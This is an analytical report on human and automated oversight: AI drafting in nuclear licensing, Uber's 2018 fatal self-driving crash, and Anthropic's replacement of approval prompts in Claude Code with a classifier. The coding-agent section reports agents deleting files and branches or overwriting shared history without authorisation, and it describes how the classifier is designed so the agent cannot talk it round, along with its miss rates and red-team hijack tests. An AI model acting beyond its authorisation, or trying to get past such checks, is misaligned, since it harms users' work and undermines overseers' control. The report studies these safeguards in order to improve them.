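They also doubt that checking a draft is a good substitute for writing one. Automation bias makes subtle errors in convincing text hard to spot, and they expect a review careful enough to overcome it would take longer than writing the document unaided. They cite a 2025 NASA literature review by Mallory Graydon and Sarah Lehman, who found no studies of how automating safety arguments affects the people supervising the work. Those supervisors may also become less able to judge a draft over time. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) lists the loss of skills among operators, regulators and researchers as a risk.

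Some of this evidence is out of date. Guerra and Khlaaf rely on error rates from models of GPT-4o's generation, and on a study in which AI tools from early 2025 made experienced programmers 19% slower. Better models weaken the argument about accuracy, but an engineer who uses them still skips the thinking. They could also make checking harder, since a reviewer who has read 300 pages without finding an error may miss the doubled leak limit on the next one.

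The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* calls on the US government to prohibit all use of generative AI in nuclear permitting. The argument about writing doesn't justify a total ban, because a tool that finds an old test report doesn't do the engineer's thinking.

### The case for automating it

Much of the work involves little fresh thinking. Experts had already analysed the hazards before Gordian converted DOE's analysis into the NRC's format, so a team spending a month on the conversion would mostly have rearranged their findings. Gordian also listed missing and inconsistent information, which a tired team might overlook. Licence renewals raise many of the same questions from plant to plant, and the NRC aims to finish each review in under 14,000 staff hours. Any hours AI saves on routine sections could go to the difficult ones.

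Jackson Harter, a computational scientist at INL, told Cowboy State Daily that this is already happening, and that faster drafting leaves his team more time to develop and test safety measures. In a University of Wyoming project led by Laura de Sousa Oliveira, AI adds to the analysis by linking established computer models of heat in nuclear fuel and catching common errors, so the team can run simulations faster.

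Slow licensing also harms people, a point Trump's order makes when it mentions the health effects of pollution from substitute forms of energy. A one-gigawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time generates about 7.9 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. If coal plants supply that electricity instead, and their pollution kills 20 people per terawatt-hour (a round number chosen for illustration), each year of delay leads to about 160 deaths. A review that caused such a delay would have to reduce accident risk a great deal to be worth it.

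The calculation holds only if a faster licence gets the reactor running sooner and the reactor replaces coal. If the developer is still waiting for fuel or money, a quicker review saves no lives. If the reactor supplies a new data centre that nobody would otherwise have built, the coal plant keeps running. But neither objection applies to every project, and where the review is what delays a reactor that would replace coal, a slow review can do more harm than it prevents.

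Supporters add that people still make the decisions. Harter says AI can do "between 70 and 90%" of a task, but that the expert must check the result and is responsible for it. The applicant's engineers sign the application, and the NRC then reviews it. These checks are most useful when they are independent. If an applicant drafts with one AI model and a reviewer searches and summarises with a similar one, both may overlook the same thing. INL's tool and SimplifAI both used OpenAI models. DOE also plans an AI agent to check AI-written documents against NRC guidance before anyone submits them.

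### Would reviewers still catch the errors?

An experiment could answer much of this. Two groups of qualified reviewers, only one of which uses AI, could check safety documents containing planted errors, such as a doubled leak limit or a missing accident. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of errors without AI and 80% with it. For the experiment to have a good chance of detecting that difference, each group would need to check documents containing about 200 planted errors in total. That would take many documents and a lot of expert time, but far less time than a single reactor review.

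Testing Guerra and Khlaaf's main claim would require a different experiment, because a hazard that nobody thought of doesn't appear as an error in the text. Two teams could analyse the same new design, one writing its own safety analysis and the other starting from an AI draft. A third group could then compare the hazards they found. Repeating this for several designs would show whether starting from an AI draft limits what engineers look for.

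None of the published tests did either. Sinha Roy and colleagues had analysts comment on one AI-written chapter, but gave them no human-written version in the same format for comparison. They acknowledge that there is "no objective standard" for judging such documents. DOE relied on one expert. INL and Atomic Canyon agreed in September 2025 to develop benchmarks for nuclear AI, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Atomic Canyon partners with INL on AI benchmarks*, and DOE is preparing a scoring guide for Gordian. Both could measure how good the tools are, but not how well people check their output.

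The NRC's own figures cannot settle the question either. Its chief AI officer, Caroline Carusone, said in September 2026 that she would consider AI a success if inspectors spent less time on administration and reviewers found information faster, without any loss of quality. Time is easy to measure, but the agency has published no matching count of errors caught. Shorter reviews also don't prove that AI saved the time, because the NRC has changed its deadlines, staffing and procedures as well. It finished the newer NuScale review in May 2025, three months before it launched SimplifAI.

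DOE next plans a pilot that could supply some of the missing evidence. Companies would volunteer safety analyses that regulators have already approved, which come with a record of what human reviewers questioned and corrected. If the companies also provide earlier drafts, DOE could give those drafts to new reviewers who use AI and count how many of the same problems the new reviewers find.

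## Uber's 2018 self-driving crash and the removal of human backups

The person supervising a self-driving test car may have two or three seconds to notice a mistake and brake, while an engineer checking an AI-written safety document can reread a doubtful page. On the night of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a self-driving test car run by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Herzberg was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The car's operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television show on her phone.

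The main account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States. It shows that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never braked hard.

### The last six seconds

Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with its own driving software, cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route, travelling just under the 45 mph speed limit. Herzberg was walking from the median on the car's left toward the right side of the road. There were street lights where she was crossing, but no crosswalk.

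| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted path and the car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and driving along the next lane |
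| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | The delay ends; an alarm sounds and the car plans to slow down gently |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Vasquez takes the wheel |

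Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The repeated label changes caused more harm than any single wrong label. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, which it needed to work out the direction of movement. Herzberg was crossing the road, but the software kept treating her as something that had just appeared. It assumed that an unknown object would stay still and that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane.

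Correctly labelling the victim as a pedestrian might not have been enough to prevent the crash. The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only after tracking that person continuously as a pedestrian. Uber trained its operators with motorised dummies that imitated jaywalkers, so it knew that people crossed this way. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered real jaywalkers.

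### Fewer false stops and weaker braking

The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required decelerating at more than 7 metres per second squared, or changing the deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when that second began. It then braked as hard as those limits allowed only if that would avoid the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

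Uber said it added the delay because of false alarms. A car that brakes hard for no reason on a busy road can injure people. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents in self-driving mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of those cars had braked unexpectedly, but the number makes Uber's concern plausible. The agency accepted that a short delay may be reasonable in a system still under development.

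Uber was also concerned about comfort, and used the term "bad experience" for hard braking, jerking or anything else that might startle passengers. According to CityLab (2018), its cars averaged two miles between such incidents on one Tempe loop in a week of March 2017. A 2018 Business Insider investigation of the self-driving unit, based on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees, found that in November 2017 a product team set a target of one bad experience per ride for a big year-end demonstration. At the March rate, an 11-mile ride would have had five or six.

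Two days after the team sent out that target, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off emergency actions such as hard braking and swerving. They said a sudden manoeuvre was dangerous if the operator didn't take over and other drivers weren't paying attention. One employee told Business Insider that gentler responses might also make the ride smoother. The timing suggests that the comfort target played a part, but the email supports only the safety explanation.

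The one-second delay may have mattered less than the limits on braking. When the emergency began, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg, with 1.2 seconds left before impact. Its deceleration could rise by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum of 7. Without the delay but with the same limits, the car would still have hit her at roughly the low to mid 30s in mph, compared with the actual 39 mph. Uber later raised the limit on how fast deceleration could rise from 5 to 20, which would have reduced the impact speed further, to roughly the low 20s. Police considered braking at 0.92 g possible on that road. If the car had braked that hard instantly, it would have needed about 21 metres to stop from 43 mph and might just have stopped in time.

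The Volvo also came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could respond to pedestrians. Both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread signals, and that the brake controller couldn't choose between conflicting commands. Turning Volvo's system off avoided these problems but removed the only other automatic protection against hitting a pedestrian.

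In Volvo's simulation of the crash, its own system braked 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movement. Sometimes slowing down was enough, because it gave her time to walk clear. In the other three variations, the car hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo assumed its sensors worked perfectly, and it had a reputation to protect. The car was also going slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which the NTSB says the system could respond to pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, restaged the crash with a dummy and found that a standard XC90 either missed it or hit it at a much lower speed.

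By December 2018, nine months after the crash, Uber had resolved the conflict by changing its radar frequency and agreeing with Volvo which system's braking command would take priority. It had also removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in false alarms. But it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so its report is weak evidence about how often the cars would brake unnecessarily at 45 mph.

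### From two operators to one

With the car's emergency braking restricted, the operator was the main protection against a collision. Until autumn 2017, Uber's test cars carried two people, one in the driver's seat watching the road and the other recording anything unusual on a laptop. After installing a tablet that made recording simpler, Uber gave both jobs to one person. It told the NTSB that the change let it run more test cars. Fortune (2018), citing the New York Times, reported that some employees had safety concerns about the change. Business Insider reported that a software engineer compared the new arrangement to looking at a phone 10 to 15% of the time.

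Second operators would have added little to Uber's spending on self-driving. Uber had 254 operators in Tempe. If a partner for each cost $60,000 a year (an invented figure), the total would be about $15 million a year. That is 2.5% of the $600 million the self-driving unit spent annually, according to Business Insider's sources.

Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving unit, warned its top executives that the software was dangerous and that backup drivers were not properly trained, as Efrati reported in *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*. He proposed putting a second person back in each car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018).

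A second operator might not have seen Herzberg either, since that person's job involved looking at a laptop. But with a colleague in the next seat, Vasquez would have been less likely to stream a show. While the car was moving on public roads that night, she spent 34% of the time looking down toward her phone. On the first lap, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the street where the crash later happened. She last looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start braking in time to stop.

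The NTSB called this distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the weakness in human backups that Kroll and colleagues describe. This complacency tends to be worse when a system seldom fails, and Vasquez had already completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode.

Uber filmed each operator but rarely checked the video, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. It still caught 18 operators breaking its phone ban between April 2017 and February 2018. It fired nine and retrained nine. With so few checks, the true number was probably higher. Investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed Vasquez's video before the crash. The company had rewarded her for her work in the last quarter of 2017.

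Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also managed safety. Business Insider reported that some employees earned bonuses for reaching milestones quickly, although Uber said that only a few people received them. In its safety report, Uber acknowledged that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". Operators may hesitate to take the wheel if their unit measures progress by the miles its cars drive without human help.

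When testing resumed in December 2018, each car again carried two people. If the person in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also created a safety department, independent of the teams that developed and tested the cars, and moved the operational safety and training teams into it.

### Cause and criminal charges

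The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was that Vasquez had not monitored the road or the automated system. It also found that Uber contributed by not assessing risks adequately, supervising its operators effectively or guarding against automation complacency, and it attributed all three failures to an "inadequate safety culture". The other contributing factors it listed were that Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona's transportation department had not overseen the tests sufficiently.

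Arizona's rules depended mainly on whether anyone was in the car. Under an order the governor signed 17 days before the crash, a company testing an empty car had to send the state a written statement that the car met certain requirements, while a company with an operator on board had to send nothing. The state relied on the operator as a safeguard without asking how companies would keep that person alert.

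Prosecutors brought criminal charges only against Vasquez. The local county attorney's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the decision to a neighbouring county. The Yavapai County Attorney (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. Newsday (2023) reported that she pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser charge of endangerment and was sentenced to three years of supervised probation. The Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* explains that the court could reduce the felony to a misdemeanour if she completes probation. Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family. In 2020 it announced the sale of its self-driving unit to the start-up Aurora, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023).

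Vasquez could have prevented the crash by watching the road, which is a good reason to hold her responsible. But replacing her with another lone operator would have left the same weak braking and the same unwatched camera in place.

### The case against waiting

Four months before the crash, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a policy research organisation, argued that keeping self-driving cars off public roads until they were nearly perfect could lead to hundreds of thousands of avoidable deaths. In *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), they used a model to compare 500 possible futures. Releasing the cars early saved more lives in the long term in all 500, and in the near term in most.

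In one example from the model, Americans can buy self-driving cars in 2020 that are 10% safer than the average human driver. The cars are about 90% safer by 2035, account for 80% of all miles driven after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators allow only nearly perfect cars, which go on sale in 2040. Buyers trust them more, so the cars account for 80% of miles after only 30 years, but they save just 580,000 lives by 2070.

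The first self-driving cars account for few of the extra lives saved. About 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. If self-driving cars that were 10% safer had driven 1% of the miles that year, they would have prevented about 37 of those deaths. Most of the benefit comes later, because drivers start switching 20 years sooner and the cars improve as they cover more miles.

The results therefore depend on how fast the cars improve and how quickly people adopt them. Kalra and Groves (2017) state in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that users supply these assumptions and that the model does not predict them. The case for early release is weaker if companies can make their cars much safer with small fleets, because they would then have less need to learn by putting barely better cars on the road.

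Kalra also warned that a backlash after a crash could stop the whole industry and lead to the most deaths of all. She thought the cars should probably be released when they were somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her husband co-founded the self-driving company Nuro and said he had no influence on the work. Phil Koopman, who writes about self-driving safety, objects more broadly in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that a net reduction in harm is only the starting point for deciding whether the cars are safe enough.

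None of this justified the way Uber tested its cars. RAND's early-release scenario assumes cars that already drive more safely than people. A year before the crash, Uber's cars had averaged 0.67 miles between human interventions on the Tempe loop that CityLab described.

### Crash data for driverless cars

Far better evidence is now available from Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project. Its cars carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, published an outside analysis, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo also publishes its own comparison, which covers more recent driving.

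| | Outside analysis | Company's own analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2021 to 2024 | Through June 2026 |
| Driverless miles | About 50 million | 271.3 million |
| Comparison group | Human drivers in the same places and years, over about 222 billion miles | Human drivers in the same cities, excluding freeways and adjusted for where Waymo drives |
| All crashes serious enough to report to police | 68% fewer | |
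| Crashes with any injury | 81% fewer | 82% fewer |
| Crashes with serious injury or death | | 95% fewer |

Waymo also counts 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The company has an interest in these results, so the institute's agreement on injury crashes is reassuring. But the institute had to rely on Waymo for mileage and crash reports. It also had to judge which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police, which left 64 driverless Waymo crashes. The result varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

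Underreporting of human crashes probably biases the comparison against Waymo. People don't report many crashes that they should, so police records miss some human crashes of the kind the researchers counted for Waymo. Waymo's own analysis corrects for this when comparing injury crashes but not when comparing serious ones.

The data cannot yet show much about deaths alone. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have had about three deaths over the distance Waymo's cars covered. With a number that small, a difference could easily be due to chance.

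Waymo's record supports RAND's argument that delaying self-driving cars leads to avoidable deaths, if the reduction in injuries carries over to deaths. When its cars were driving about 4 million miles a week, Waymo estimated that they prevented one serious-injury crash every eight days. On that estimate, a 30-day pause would allow about four such crashes if the passengers travelled with average human drivers instead. But the record weakens RAND's argument that companies need to sell millions of cars that are only 10% safer in order to improve them. Waymo achieved a 68% reduction in injuries over only 50 million driverless miles, a tiny fraction of what people drove in the same cities.

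### What companies showed before removing the human

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. This resembled a staged release. As evidence that its cars were safe, Waymo (2023) cited reconstructions of fatal crashes and tests of how well its cars avoid collisions, both of which a company can do before removing the driver. It also cited its first million miles without a driver, in which its cars had two collisions of the kind that people report to police. Waymo could collect that record only after removing the driver, and a million miles was too few to show much about serious injuries.

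Uber offered much less evidence when it removed its second operator. The tablet was evidence that one person could do the recording more easily, but not that the same person could also watch the road as well as before.

Tesla launched a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat as a safety monitor. In January 2026 it began running some cars without a monitor. The safety statistics Tesla had promoted came mainly from customers' cars, in which a driver is supposed to supervise the software. They measure how well the car and a person perform together, so they are poor evidence of how the car performs alone.

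The main US federal response to driverless cars has been to collect evidence after the human backup is removed, whereas European regulators required aircraft makers to prove that one pilot was as safe as two. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving, though a 2025 amendment excused them from reporting many minor incidents. In 2019 the NTSB had recommended an earlier check that would require every company testing on public roads to submit a safety assessment for NHTSA to evaluate. At the time, these assessments were voluntary and did not need NHTSA's approval.

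Companies do not have to report how many miles they drive or whether a person was supervising. In July 2026, IIHS wrote that Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage but other companies do not, which makes it impossible to calculate their crash rates. IIHS president David Harkey said the current system was not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

Without the missing mileage, researchers also can't directly test how well human backups prevent crashes. Of the 89 Waymo crashes that the institute judged serious enough to report to police, 25 happened while a person was supervising the car, but the institute did not publish a crash rate for supervised cars. If NHTSA required every company to report its supervised and driverless miles separately, researchers could compare the two on similar roads and estimate how many crashes human supervisors prevent.

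## Coding agents: replacing approval prompts with an automated check

The AI company Anthropic has directly tested how well people check coding agents, which write and run software on a programmer's computer. Self-driving cars still lack such a test of their human checkers. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that people had caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands in an experiment, while its automated check had caught 89%. A week later it made the check the default on most subscription plans for its coding agent, Claude Code, which until then had asked users for approval by default.

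### Why agents asked first

A coding agent normally has the same rights on a computer as the person who started it, so it can delete anything that person can. Claude Code's original default was deliberately cautious, with the agent asking before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 asked users to approve individual actions.

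Agents have caused serious damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, 158 of which described confirmed harm. The reports include erased home directories, source code overwritten with placeholders and leaked passwords. Of the cases of harm or demonstrated attack with a known outcome, 40% could not be fully repaired. The collection cannot be used to estimate how often agents cause harm, because people don't report sessions in which nothing goes wrong.

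### What users did with the prompts

One request to rework a login system can produce dozens of approval prompts. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of these prompts. By August the share was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of its requests for a single action.

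A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if 1 in 100 were dangerous. The contrast with plans is also weaker evidence than it looks, because people often want to change a plan, while most single commands are routine.

Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence that the prompts had become a burden. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules allowed almost anything. Weak user review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied. In 80 of them the user had let actions run without review, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information about what the command would do, with some reports having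 both problems.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about prompts, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% approved requests by default. One interviewee "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Another, describing production pressure with three hours to deliver something, said, "I'm not going to read anything." An interviewee who sometimes bypassed the prompts complained that having to click something every 10 seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool.

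These self-reports probably overstate how careful the respondents were. Nearly half said they read requests carefully, and 76.6% said they took more care over requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. But most of Anthropic's testers, who were a different group, approved a plainly dangerous command. Salerno and colleagues also warn toolmakers not to treat repeated approval as a preference, since it may reflect fatigue or a deadline. A tool that learned from such approvals would permanently allow actions that users had approved only because they were tired or rushed.

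### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's auto mode replaces the prompts. It immediately allows actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, and edits inside the project folder, which the programmer can inspect and reverse with version control, software that keeps earlier versions of files. A language model, called the classifier, decides whether to allow or block everything else, including shell commands and changes outside the project. Auto mode also suspends the user's broadest standing permissions, which would otherwise let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.

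The classifier first runs as a fast filter, which gives a one-word answer and has instructions to block when in doubt. If the filter flags an action, the classifier runs a slower, step-by-step review of the same information to make the final decision. Most actions pass the filter, so the slower review adds little to the total cost.

The classifier has more than twenty default rules against actions such as destroying data, sending it outside the organisation or skipping a safety check. It must also judge whether the user authorised the action. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (unused versions of the code). The agent set out to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Auto mode should block that deletion because the request was vague and the action irreversible.

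The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. At launch the classifier was also a Claude model, so it may still have missed some of the same problems as the agent.

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. In one long session at Anthropic, auto mode stopped commands that would have shut down AI training jobs running on hundreds of processors.

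### The price of fewer false stops

Anthropic tested the classifier for false stops on 10,000 actions from its own employees' sessions, and for misses on 52 real cases in which an agent had tried something dangerous that the user had not authorised.

| | False stops | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Fast filter followed by slower review | 0.4% | 17% |

The slower review removed about 95% of the false stops but more than doubled the misses. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

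In the first section's invented example, where 1 action in 10,000 causes a $50,000 loss, the additional misses would cost about $0.52 per action. The slower review avoids about 8 false stops per 100 actions, so it pays for itself only if each false stop costs more than about $6.40. After a false stop in auto mode, the agent usually has to make one more attempt, which probably costs much less than that.

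But with the fast filter alone, false stops would bring an agent to the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 harmless actions on average, and it would then have to wait for its user. With the slower review, it would reach the limit after about 5,000. The case for the slower review therefore depends largely on how valuable it is to let agents work unattended for hours, and also on how rare harmful actions are. If they are ten times rarer than in the example, the break-even cost of a false stop falls to about $0.64.

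Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for people who carefully reviewed every action. It recommended auto mode mainly to people already skipping the checks. It is unclear from this how many of the people who still answered the prompts were reviewing them carefully.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

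The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic's figures allow a fuller comparison:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, the testers caught 6. Adding the testers as a second safeguard after the automated check would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers might have paid more attention if the check had removed most of the other prompts, but the experiment did not test that.

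The testers also caught a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's results did not change with session length. The human decline is consistent with approval fatigue, although part of it may reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, for example people who clicked quickly.

Fatigue cannot explain most of the misses, however, because the testers started below even the 20% floor of Turan's simulated reviewer. Even with shorter sessions or more breaks, they would have approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

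The testers' average is just above the 12% needed to break even in the first section's example, but their performance after 50 prompts is well below it.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. It started with sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged, from accounts whose owners had agreed to the use of their data. A model then graded each session on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 out of 10 for severity, the level of deleting rows from a company's live database. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode.

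These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they could differ even if both modes were equally safe. Suppose each mode produces 60 seriously harmful sessions per 100,000, and the monitoring flags all of them. If the monitoring also flags harmless sessions, for a total of 1,000 flagged per 100,000 under manual approval and 2,500 in auto mode, the shares are 6% and 2.4%. Anthropic does not give the flagging rates, so nobody outside the company can rule out this explanation.

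Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic advises people to manually review important changes to production systems (the live systems that customers depend on), so the manual sessions may have involved more dangerous work. Session length could bias the comparison the other way if auto mode sessions contained more actions, because each session would have had more chances to go wrong.

Among companies that adopted auto mode, its users completed about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. Some of that difference may exist because the most productive programmers adopted auto mode first.

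### Does the result hold elsewhere?

Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has an interest in showing that agents can safely run for hours without stopping. Its testers also had no files of their own to lose, and people protecting their own work might read prompts more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

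The automated check probably benefited more from the choice of commands than from the testers' lack of involvement. Clearly dangerous commands are relatively easy for a classifier to recognize. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on much harder cases. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests that make the user's aim clear but leave open how far the agent may go. The agent's responses included 253 actions that changed something.

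Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped. More than a third of the 253 actions were edits inside the project folder, which auto mode does not send to the classifier. Among the 160 actions the classifier did evaluate, it still missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues note that their results do not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they made their requests deliberately ambiguous. They ran the test in the spring, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a command would discard unsaved changes to the code. Finding out whether people would do better would require showing human reviewers the same actions.

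In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in October that more information can help a great deal. The same short command can delete temporary files in one project and source code in another, depending on the program it starts. Wu and colleagues therefore built a check that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, then gives a record of what changed to a model, which decides whether to keep the changes.

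Wu and colleagues compared this check with auto mode inside Claude Code on 682 tasks in which the obvious way to carry out a reasonable request would cause harm. Harm still occurred in 14.8% of the tasks with auto mode and 10.0% with the new check. On another 102 tasks, where the wording of the command did not reveal the danger, the figures were 62.7% and 6.9%. The new check also blocked fewer harmless commands. They used other companies' models as both the agent and the classifier, so the comparison tests auto mode's design more than the product Anthropic's customers use.

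A person reading an approval prompt lacks the same information that auto mode lacks. Some users who approve a dangerous action are therefore not being careless, because nothing on the screen could have warned them. Anthropic's testers did not have this excuse, since they could see the dangerous command.

Anthropic also brought in outside firms to attack auto mode. After it made changes in response to attacks by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, the classifier's miss rate on those and similar attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In a separate evaluation by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent succeeded. But even with permission checks bypassed, only 0.09% of the attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so that result is due far more to the models than to the check.

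### Redesigning the prompt

People did much better in the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none with a software background, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve each action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

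These participants had nothing real at stake either, so a lack of personal risk cannot fully explain the poor result in Anthropic's experiment. But their prompts were different. Each described the action in everyday language and named the recipient, the data or the amount of money. There were only 18 prompts, and more than a third deserved a refusal, which gave people a reason to stay alert. Participants also responded differently depending on the consequences, approving 88% of the unrequested calls to an airport but only 21% of the unrequested public posts about the user's travels.

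In another version of the experiment, a model allowed eight harmless actions by itself and sent the other ten to the participant for approval, including all seven unrequested ones. Participants approved those seven 46% of the time. Some of them may have wanted the lounge pass. Yan counted any action the task did not call for as overreach, even if the participant was happy to have it done.

Giving people more control in advance did not help. Yan asked another group to set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, which postponed the decisions, and then approved most of the unrequested actions when prompted. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who were asked to approve each action.

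Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested four designs for the approval prompt in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. Eighty volunteers each saw one design and judged 12 requests, half of them malicious.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
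| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

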